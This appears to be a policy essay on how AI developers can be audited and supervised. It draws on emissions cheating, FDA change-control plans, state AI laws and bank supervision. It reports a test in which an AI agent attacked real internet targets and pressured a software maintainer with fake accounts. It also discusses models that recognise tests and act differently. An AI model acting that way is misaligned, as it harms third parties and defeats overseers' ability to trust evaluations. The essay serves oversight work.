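An AI auditor can attack a copy of a model for a week while the original keeps serving customers, whereas an inspector can't burst a refinery's only reactor to find out how strong it is. The auditor can also repeat a test many times to catch behaviour that appears only occasionally.

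In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran one cybersecurity test 122 times across seven models. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reported that in ten of the runs an agent acted against real targets on the internet. A single run chosen at random had an 8% chance of showing this. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, but an auditor can be sure that testing a copy is safe only if the copy can't reach real systems or people.

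Software can also keep a far more complete record of its behavior than a steel wall can. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for further break-ins. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

An AI developer can reconstruct its past in more detail than any refinery could, but only if someone searches the right records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included the fourth incident, from January. The company found that set in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

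Finally, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can sometimes withdraw it, or return to an earlier version, within minutes, which is much faster than replacing a corroded vessel. But the developer has to detect the problem before it can respond. Shivam reported that AISI contained its incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but the test runs had already been going on for three days. A developer also can't withdraw a model once it has published the model's files for anyone to download, and customers who depend on a model may resist losing it suddenly.

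### The cars that recognised a test

Large-scale testing helps much less if the software behaves differently during tests. The best-documented example comes from the car industry.

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the United States, where strict new limits on nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant, were about to take effect. The company admitted, in a statement of facts agreed with the Department of Justice, that supervisors had realised they couldn't meet the limits and still sell enough cars. Engineers working under them wrote software to cheat on the emissions test.

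Regulators measured emissions by running cars on rollers through a published pattern of speeds, and Volkswagen's software detected that pattern. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's account of the signals the software used, which included the car's speed, steering wheel position, engine running time and air pressure. The cars met the standard during tests, but on the road the software weakened their pollution controls, and some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. About 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had software of this kind, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

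The company later used an update to improve the deception. In 2012 its engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on their exhaust systems. They made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether the steering wheel was turning. Volkswagen installed the update in new cars and, during maintenance, in cars that customers already owned. Employees told regulators that it was meant to improve the cars. Requiring companies to report every update wouldn't have exposed the cheating, because Volkswagen announced this one and lied about its purpose.

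More frequent official tests wouldn't have helped either, since Volkswagen's cars would have passed them all. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the cheating by testing three cars on the road and finding that two of them far exceeded the limit. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and gave regulators false explanations until August 2015. Then an employee, against instructions, told California's regulator that the cars controlled emissions differently on the rollers used for official tests.

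In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), researchers drove a car through the official European emissions test and two altered versions, in which the speed stayed within 15 km/h of the original. One version made little difference to nitrogen oxide emissions, but the other more than tripled them. A jump like this shows that passing the official test is weak evidence about ordinary driving, and it gives the auditor something specific to ask about. It doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because an engine might handle the altered pattern badly for innocent reasons.

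According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some recent AI models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. At Volkswagen, people had written the code that detected tests, so an employee could eventually reveal it. An AI model might learn during training to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending or knowing it. Interviewing even honest staff may therefore not uncover the problem.

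This makes reassuring results harder to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. The result is reassuring only to the extent that the models would behave the same way in real work.

For AI, the nearest equivalent of driving on the road is comparing test results with logs of real use. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 10,000 test tasks but 40 of every 10,000 real ones. The agent may be recognising the tests, or the tests may be too easy. Either way, the auditor shouldn't rely on the test results until someone has explained the difference.

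### Old and new hazards in the same plant

The distinction between machinery and software is not sharp. A diesel car contains both, as do most modern industrial plants, which is why Britain's nuclear regulator has a rule specifically for safety software.

Steel can also fail in ways that resemble a software fault. According to the pressure vessel code, most brittle fractures have occurred the first time a vessel came under high stress, so the weakness was there before any wear. If a part fails because someone used the wrong material, the inspector has to consider whether other equipment contains the same error. Corrosion can also go unseen under insulation that looks sound from outside. An inspector who relied only on the average corrosion rate would miss all three problems.

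Much about an AI company changes slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance, safety culture, incident response and security in depth once or twice a year. A data centre's locks, cameras and backup power supplies can wear out, and its guards can gradually stop following procedures.

The corrosion formula doesn't apply to something like a board committee, but the vessel code also covers equipment that doesn't fit the formula. A pressure relief valve, for example, opens to let gas or liquid out before a vessel bursts. The code normally requires a test at least every five years, or every ten if the contents are clean and don't corrode the valve. If an inspector finds a valve stuck, the code requires a shorter interval unless a review shows that the valve will work reliably on the current one. A regulator could treat data-centre security the same way, inspecting it yearly at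 first and returning sooner if it found, say, that former employees' passes still opened the doors.

The code also lets each zone of a large vessel have its own inspection interval, since some zones may corrode faster than others. Audit intervals at an AI company need to vary at least as much, because its door locks may stay the same for years while its engineers rewrite the instructions to its models every week.

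## How can an audit stay valid while the system keeps changing?

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each safety claim at the pace its subject changes. Governance and other slow-moving matters need an in-depth review only once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident should trigger a review of whether the company applied its controls and made a sound decision about the risk. A deployed system's behaviour, its configuration and the ways people use it can change at any time, so software should monitor them continuously and raise an alert when any of them moves outside the limits the auditor approved.

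Auditors should check a claim more often if its subject changes quickly, if an error would be dangerous, if the evidence for it is uncertain, or if the audit is meant to give a high level of assurance. Things that normally change slowly can also change suddenly. If the head of safety resigns in March, an auditor who reviewed governance in January shouldn't wait until the following January to look again.

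Many important claims depend on things that change at different speeds. For example, a developer might claim that it would notice if its model helped someone plan an attack. Whether that is true depends on the monitoring software, how well the developer tested that software before the latest release, and whether enough staff are reading the alerts. Brundage and colleagues therefore want one lead auditor to combine the evidence.

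### Conclusions that lapse

An audit report is dated, but readers usually can't tell from it how long its conclusions will hold. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it.

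Suppose an auditor finds that a monitoring system caught 18 of 20 planted attacks. The auditor could add that this finding applies only while the model version stays the same, the system monitors all traffic, and the model can't run code. If the developer lets the model run code in March, the finding lapses that day, even if the next full audit is nine months away. The monitoring may still work well, but nobody has tested it on a model that can run code.

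Certificates still need an expiry date, because a condition can fail unnoticed and the auditor may have left an important one off the list.

The hardest part is deciding which changes are material, meaning large enough to cast doubt on an earlier conclusion. Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but Brundage and colleagues note that AI has no agreed equivalent, such as how much a model's capabilities must grow before it needs a new certificate. If small changes counted as material, auditors would have to return every week, but a looser definition could leave a certificate in force long after the system it described was gone.

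A developer that lost its certificate with every update would have a reason to delay security fixes, or to describe large changes as small ones. A regulator could let developers install urgent fixes immediately, as long as an auditor checked them within, say, two weeks.

### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a medical device sold in the United States must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For devices that use AI, the maker can instead ask the FDA to approve some future changes along with the device itself. It does this with a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

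- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making the changes, which covers data, retraining, testing and release, and sets the pass marks in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

The FDA's August 2025 version of this guidance keeps the same three parts.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of skin cancer in photographs from two types of camera. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on more photographs and to add a third type of camera. The plan lets the company release a new version without asking the FDA again only if that version passes the agreed tests, and the company must document the change. The company would need a new application to make the software detect a different disease, because changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. It would generally also need one to change the plan itself. The FDA recommends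 that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a plan can't simply promise "general improvements".

The FDA expects a device's maker to compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version. AI regulators should copy this rule, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a chatbot complies with 1% of harmful requests in testing, and a regulator treats a rise of more than one percentage point as material. Ten updates that each add 0.8 points would raise the rate to 9%, but none would count as material if the developer compared each version only with the previous one. A comparison with the original would show a material rise at the second update, when the rate reached 2.6%.

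A company's freedom to make changes also depends on its internal controls. In its strictest approval process, the FDA must reject a maker's plan for changes if the maker's quality controls don't meet FDA rules. A maker that has good controls and passes a thorough review at the start gets fewer reviews later. But the FDA doesn't intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, so if it approved a bad test, several versions could pass that test before anyone noticed.

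Change control plans would suit some parts of an AI system better than others. A developer could plan monthly updates to a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, with a fixed set of tests for each update. It couldn't plan for its next generation of models this way, because it doesn't know what they will be able to do. A general-purpose model also has no narrow intended use against which to judge whether a change has gone too far.

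### Auditing the carmaker as well as the car

Carmakers can now change a car's software over the air after selling it. Two regulations deal with this: UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on cybersecurity, and *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), on software updates. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency describes both as "audit based", unlike conventional vehicle regulations. Its staff examine vehicles, but they also assess the manufacturer's management systems and interview people.

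The authority first audits how the carmaker manages security or updates, and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. Even a carmaker with excellent procedures still needs separate approval for each type of vehicle. For cybersecurity approval, the authority checks the carmaker's documents and tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, mainly those against the highest risks. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, follows the same order for updates, according to its *Software updates*.

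Regulation 155 also requires carmakers to report between audits, at least once a year, what their monitoring has found, including new kinds of attack, and to confirm that their protections still work. The authority must verify this information and can withdraw the certificate if the reporting is inadequate. The carmaker must also report any change to a vehicle that affects its cybersecurity. The authority then either accepts that the existing approval covers the change or carries out a further assessment.

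Regulation 156 comes closest to a working test for material changes. Before an update, the carmaker has to consider whether:

- it will have to modify entries in the documents behind the approval
- earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle
- any change to the vehicle's functions will affect its approval.

The carmaker must also record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it passed its tests. An identification number can link the approved systems to their software versions, so an inspector can find out which software a car is running.

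An AI regulator could use the question about test results almost unchanged. The regulator would not have to measure how large a change is, only ask whether the old evidence still applies. A one-sentence edit to a model's instructions could be material, while a complete rewrite of the company's billing system might not be.

However, the carmaker answers these questions first, and the authority may not hear about an update that the carmaker considers minor, or may get a false account of one, as regulators did from Volkswagen. To guard against this, an AI regulator could require a complete log of changes and check a random sample of those the developer had called immaterial. If the developer had classified all 60 changes in a sample correctly, then by the 3/n rule it had probably misclassified fewer than 5% of all the changes it called immaterial.

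When a certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid under Regulation 156, but Regulation 155 treats the expiry as a modification of the approvals of the vehicles concerned, and the authority may withdraw them. Regulation 155's stricter rule seems better for AI, at least for certificates that cover monitoring and security, because those measures protect a model only while the company keeps running them properly. Car regulators haven't fully settled when approvals remain valid, and their working group has been reviewing proposals on the question, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Cyber Security task force (aka CS/OTA) status report to GRVA*.

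### Rating the company instead of the product

In 2017 the FDA began a pilot program for medical software. If a company had shown that it developed software well, the agency might review its new products more quickly, or skip the review for some of them. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* lists the pilot's four elements: an appraisal of the company, a decision about whether a given product needed a review before sale, a shorter review if it did, and monitoring of the product in use.

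Only nine companies took part in the FDA's software precertification pilot. The agency's report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), attributes this to a federal paperwork law that requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more organisations. The FDA also had to limit the formal pilot to one approval route, De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. As a result, few products were available to test.

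The FDA tried the method on past applications and planned to compare mock reviews with its normal reviews of new ones. Every product still went through the normal process, so we can't tell from the pilot whether lighter reviews would have let more unsafe products through.

It did produce some practical lessons about appraising companies. The FDA identified 250 measures that companies might track, in nine categories that included complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). The agency learned more from measures of how well a company's processes worked over time than from the written procedures alone. Remote appraisals were useful, but in-person ones went much deeper. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

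The FDA also struggled to pass findings from the people who appraised a company to those who reviewed its products. Either a brief statement that the company had qualified or a detailed report could work. Medium-length summaries worked worst, because they raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who hadn't seen an appraisal. The same problem could easily arise if one team rated an AI developer's internal assurance and another examined its models.

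In September 2022 the FDA ended its Pre-Cert pilot and concluded that the approach wasn't practical without new legislation. At least one expert had warned the agency about this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

Better laws wouldn't have solved everything, because the FDA found that appraising a company couldn't replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. These reviews were particularly valuable for novel or higher-risk products. Even for low-risk products, the FDA needed to do more work to determine when an appraisal would be enough. But some information about how a company develops software applies to all its products, so the FDA thought a good appraisal could spare reviewers from examining the same processes each time.

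Nine volunteer companies are weak evidence, and they were probably better organised than average. Still, the FDA's conclusion fits what the UN regulations require of carmakers. An AI regulator could examine once how a developer designs, runs and records its tests, and use the findings for several models. It would still need to examine each new model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

### One model, from January to April

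Suppose an auditor spends 20 person-weeks in January examining a chatbot and reaches five favourable conclusions. In February the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller dataset) to make it better at coding. In March it gives the model tools to browse the web and run code. In April the developer's engineers start using a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public one to edit the company's own software. After each step, the auditor retests any conclusions that have lapsed.

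| Conclusion in January (person-weeks to test) | February: fine-tuning | March: new tools | April: internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help with biological weapons (2) | Lapses | Quick check | Lapses for internal use |
| The model can't carry out a serious cyberattack (4) | Lapses | Lapses | Stands |
| Monitoring catches most misuse (4) | Quick check | Lapses | Lapses for internal use |
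| The model's files are safe from theft (6) | Stands | Quick check | Lapses |
| The head of safety can stop a release (4) | Stands | Stands | Quick check |

Fine-tuning in February changes the model, so the auditor can't assume that it still refuses the same requests. Better coding skills may also make it better at hacking. The monitoring system hasn't changed and still reads the same kind of conversation, so a small sample should show whether it still works. The locks on the data centre and the powers of the head of safety don't depend on how the model writes code.

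In March the model keeps the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), but it can now act on its answers. A model that could only describe a cyberattack in February may be able to carry one out. The monitoring conclusion lapses because the auditor had tested whether the system recognised dangerous conversations, not dangerous commands. The tests of refusals still apply to ordinary conversations, but the auditor should check whether the model also refuses harmful instructions hidden in web pages. The auditor should also confirm that code the model runs can't reach the company's sensitive files.

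In April nothing changes for the public, so the conclusions about the public product remain valid. The conclusion about cyberattacks also holds if the auditor tested the model in March without safeguards and with tools as powerful as those the engineers give it. But the internal version lacks some of the safeguards behind the other results, and the public monitoring system may not cover it. The security conclusion was based on the assumption that a thief would be a person, but the company now has a software agent inside its network that might copy files by mistake or because an attacker has tricked it. The auditor should also ask whether the head of safety had any say in the decision, since the power to stop public releases may not extend to internal use.

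Repeating the whole audit after each step would take 60 person-weeks. Retesting only what lapsed takes 26 (6 in February, 8 in March and 12 in April), plus the quick checks. The saving depends on the auditor having written down in January the assumptions behind each conclusion.

April's step causes the most retesting, even though the developer hasn't changed the model. A regulator that counted a change as material only if the model's test scores rose could notice February's fine-tuning but miss April's internal use. A change control plan could have covered the fine-tuning, with pass marks agreed in January for refusals and hacking ability. It shouldn't have covered the other two steps, because they changed what the model could do in the world and whom it could harm.

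### What continuous monitoring can't replace

One objection to continuous monitoring is that it mostly measures what is easy to log, such as errors, refusals and alerts. It is much harder to log whether a model is deceptive, or whether managers ignored a warning because a launch was close. If a developer's rating depends on the logged numbers, the developer may also work more on improving them than on safety.

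The objection to using monitoring as proof of safety is largely right. Suppose a developer's monitoring system raises 100 alerts a week in May and 20 a week in June. The model may be behaving better, but the developer may have made the system less sensitive, or the model may have started misbehaving in ways the system doesn't recognise. Planting a few known cases of misuse each week would reveal a general loss of sensitivity, but not a blind spot like the one in OpenAI's monitoring.

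Monitoring is much better at detecting that an audit conclusion has lapsed. Software can reliably record when someone switches on a new tool, changes an alert threshold or gives internal accounts access to the model, and several of the January conclusions depended on these simple facts. The developer's staff control the logs, though, so the regulator would still need short random visits to check that the logs are complete.

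Even complete logs cover only what has already happened. Ten million ordinary conversations provide little evidence of how much a model could help a skilled attacker who hasn't tried it yet, so someone has to test for that deliberately. Auditors also can't determine from logs whether alert thresholds are set correctly, because that takes expert judgement about how much risk is acceptable. If a log shows that a manager closed a serious alert after two minutes, the auditor has to ask the manager and the person who raised the alert why.

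## What do current AI rules and proposals require?

An auditor can question a manager about a closed alert only if a law or a contract obliges the company to cooperate. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that apply to frontier AI developers, but none of these laws makes outside checks fewer or shorter for a developer that checks itself well. Whether a law covers a developer depends mainly on the company's revenue and on how many arithmetic operations it used to train a model.

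| Law | Main threshold | Outside checking | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ operations | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | None required | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | None required | Starts 1 January 2027 |
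| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | Yearly independent audit | Starts 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of how carefully a company works. It is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a developer that trains models more efficiently could build a very capable one without crossing the threshold. The number of covered models may grow quickly too. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Treating every covered developer alike would then require many more auditors than it does now.

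### Europe's exception for similar models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risk. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused and must show compliance another way.

A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The Code makes two exceptions. A developer that searched early and still found no suitable evaluator can go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer can also skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which means that:

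- the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin
- no known difference in design, capabilities or safeguards would be likely to raise the risk.

If a developer releases a large model in spring after a full assessment, and a smaller, cheaper version in autumn, the smaller one could easily qualify for the exception, but a more capable successor wouldn't because its scores would be higher.

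This exception depends on the model, not the company, so a developer with a safety team in name only can use it as freely as one with an excellent team. It resembles the aviation rule that lets a manufacturer reuse a well-proven part. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and the reference model doesn't need to have passed a full assessment under the Code if it was on the market before the Code came out and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

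The Act itself ties scrutiny more closely to the quality of a company's assurance. If a developer's information isn't enough to judge whether it complies, the European Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. Poor documentation can therefore bring more scrutiny, although good documentation doesn't exempt a signatory from outside evaluation. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

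### Disclosure in California and New York

California and New York rely on disclosure. A large developer has to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that both states also require the developer to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could apparently meet this requirement by saying so.

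New York's bill originally required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but an amendment removed that duty, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Two law firms' analyses, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), agree that neither New York nor California requires any audit, although some news coverage has suggested that New York kept a one-off audit.

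New York, however, is building an office that could learn a lot about how well companies check themselves. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) sits within the state's financial regulator. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every quarter under current guidance, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, a public institution, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The financial regulator can also consider further reporting requirements. These arrangements don't commit DIGIT to look harder at the companies with the weakest assurance, but it will have some of the information it would need to do so.

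### The yearly audit in Illinois

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an independent audit. From January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Cooley, the auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and governance, identify material deviations from the law and, where appropriate, recommend improvements. These tasks are clearer than those in the White House accord, which doesn't specify whether the external auditor examines the internal team's work.

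An auditor's yearly opinion on internal controls is the kind of evidence a regulator would need to rate companies, but Illinois does not use it that way. Each developer's next audit comes a year later, however good or bad its last report was. This is probably the right choice for the first few years, because nobody yet knows from experience how reliable the opinions are.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted version and, by Cooley's account, to give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. That probably means the unredacted report, in which case the state wouldn't have to rely on an audit it can't fully read.

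The penalties are small. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer in the earlier example could save $10 million a year by cutting back internal testing, so it would still profit after paying the maximum for a single repeat violation, even if it were certain to be caught. The published summary may deter it more than the fine.

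The auditor also tests compliance with a law that lets each company write its own safety framework. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its existing safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company may submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real". If the legal framework were weaker, a developer could pass its audit without anyone checking the stronger commitments in its safety policy.

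TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgments, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection is partly fair. Auditors can verify whether a developer reported an incident within 72 hours, but they must use judgment to decide whether its governance is adequate. Financial auditors and bank examiners routinely make similar judgments about controls, though they have had decades to agree on what good controls look like.

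A federal law might replace these duties. All three states let a developer comply through a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois also requires the federal standard to mandate third-party audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's own. A federal rule modelled on California's law wouldn't be enough in Illinois.

### Amodei's proposal

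On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline is based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. The first three bear directly on audits.

A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, which would cover the months before a release. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would also test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting the government to be able to block releases,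 internal use and even training if the risk to the public is unacceptable, with a defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

Third, every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls, who would judge whether these are adequate. The evaluators could come from the government or from licensed private bodies. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* reports that Amodei suggests bank supervision as a model.

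These requirements would apply to every frontier developer, however good its internal assurance. Amodei's reason is that one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others were careful. That justifies a strong baseline for every company, but not equal scrutiny beyond it. If one developer is most likely to defect, evaluators' time is better spent there.

The proposal goes further than Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked each frontier developer to have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. Such a reviewer mostly examines work the company has chosen to write up, while an embedded evaluator can notice when the company has left work undone.

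Critics doubt that the testing could be enforced. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Business Standard that governments can't block models above a capability threshold until someone can measure it, and that Amodei concedes the measures needed for some of the blocking powers are still in development. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doesn't see how to write reporting requirements that a determined company couldn't game. Others think the plan is too mild. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

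### Who can afford the rules

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor giants because startups can't afford to comply. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his argument that compliance costs are fixed, so large labs can absorb them, especially if they sell a single family of models. In his view, the many small custom models that businesses are adopting could not bear them.

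If an audit costs $3 million a year regardless of company size, it takes 0.6% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 15% of the revenue of one earning $20 million. An established developer could reasonably welcome a rule requiring such an audit, because it would burden smaller competitors more.

How much this matters depends on where legislators set the threshold. In Illinois the $20 million company needs no audit, because the duty begins at $500 million. Amodei's principles are also aimed at frontier models and companies, which would exclude most custom business models, but they are only an outline, and a law based on them could define the frontier too broadly. Safety advocates worry that a high threshold would miss smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

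Matching audits to internal assurance could strengthen Sacks's complaint. Under the British aviation scheme, an unknown manufacturer gets the same scrutiny as a poor one until it has a record. If AI regulators did this, established developers could earn lighter audits while every new competitor paid for heavy ones. Public funding for a newcomer's first audits would reduce the disadvantage without lowering the standard.

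### Four levels of assurance

None of these laws or proposals specifies how much confidence an audit should provide. Brundage and colleagues try to fill that gap with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade the audit rather than the company. A level 2 audit gives outsiders better grounds for believing the auditor's conclusions than a level 1 audit does, but it doesn't necessarily mean the company is safer.

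At level 1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company as a whole. At level 3, they take even fewer assumptions for granted. At level 4, they can rule out any deception by the company large enough to affect their conclusions.

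Suppose a developer has a risky internal model that it doesn't mention to its auditor. A level 1 audit of the public chatbot would probably miss it, since the auditor has no reason to look elsewhere. At level 2, the auditor might notice from the company's records that it uses far more computing power than its declared models need. If the company had also falsified those records, only a level 4 audit could be expected to expose the model.

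Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally infeasible today, and call for research and early trials with the leading companies. If an AI regulator demanded proof against deception in 2027, no auditor could supply it. Level 1 is available now, and level 2 is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The paper says that choosing the level for each situation is complex, and it doesn't offer a full rule. It recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally (defined as systems no more than a year behind the best) and level 2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Both recommendations are based on capability rather than the quality of a company's internal assurance.

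This leaves room to match audit intensity to a developer's own assurance within a level. If two developers both need a level 2 audit, the auditor could repeat a small sample of evaluations at the developer with well-tested controls, run most of them afresh at the other, and still give the public equally trustworthy conclusions about both.

### Supervisors with discretion

An auditor examines what the law or contract specifies and then reports. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for GovAI, Peter Wills argues that governments should instead supervise frontier developers much as they supervise banks. He defines supervision by two powers. Supervisors can gather private information without opening a formal investigation, for example by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff. They also have discretion over how to act on it, from giving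 informal advice to delaying a product.

The law behind this would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and follow up on anything that worried them. At first they might mostly spread good practice from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could order changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

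Of the schemes discussed here, this one ties scrutiny most directly to a company's conduct. Wills expects companies to cooperate because they know that being forthcoming can lead to lighter oversight. The arrangement is flexible, but a company can't calculate in advance how far good assurance will reduce its oversight, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can do so from the CAA's table.

In the longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only where no other approach can achieve the regulator's aim, where that aim matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the most debatable, since governments have hardly tried the alternatives. Illinois, for example, won't have its first mandatory audits until 2028.

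### A permanent team for each company

Supervision can also be continuous and dedicated, meaning that information arrives all year and a team watches only one company. The largest American banks are supervised this way. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight most important bank holding companies, which sent in some reports daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly.

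There are three arguments for treating AI developers the same way. First, a company can easily game a predictable check by perfecting the report it knows the regulator will request, but it is much harder to prepare for supervisors who can ask for anything. Second, large AI companies are complicated, and a team that stays with one company learns who makes decisions there and which explanations sound wrong. Third, a permanent team can watch how the company uses unreleased models in its own research, where some of the most serious risks may arise.

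Such teams don't have to check everything. Bank supervisors focus on how well a bank manages its risks, and examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or they suspect the bank's account is misleading. An AI supervisor could likewise spend most of its time reviewing the developer's internal assurance and repeat a safety test only if the result was surprising. The depth of checking would vary with the quality of the developer's assurance, but the team would always be there to notice if that quality fell.

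Permanent supervisory teams are expensive. At the Federal Reserve's staffing levels, the accord's six signatories would need 90 to 120 full-time supervisors. A government could afford that, particularly if the companies pay through fees, as banks often do. Supervising 50 companies would be much harder, because it would take 750 to 1,000 supervisors. In that case, a regulator might reserve permanent teams for the most capable developers and audit the rest periodically.

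Staff can still evade supervisors by talking privately in person, and even a team of 20 depends on the company to select and organise most of what it reads. A visiting auditor faces the same limits, with less time and weaker powers.

Permanent teams also fit with entity-based regulation, which regulates the company rather than each of its models. Leicht, in *send them in*, argues for it because many serious risks come from decisions inside the institution, such as how to set up a training run, that no test of a finished product would reveal. He wants a few outsiders to be constantly present, able to read internal messages and logs and talk to executives. The state laws already combine model-based and entity-based rules. They use a model's training to decide who counts as a frontier developer, then reserve most duties for companies above a certain revenue, including company-wide duties such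 as governance and security.

### When supervisors side with the company

Sacks used "regulatory capture" to mean rules that protect large companies from competition. The phrase also describes officials who become too lenient with the companies they oversee. Supervision is especially vulnerable to this second kind because supervisors have wide discretion and exercise much of it in secret, since companies share sensitive information on condition of confidentiality. Outsiders usually can't see that a supervisor decided not to ask a question, though they can see that an annual audit didn't happen.

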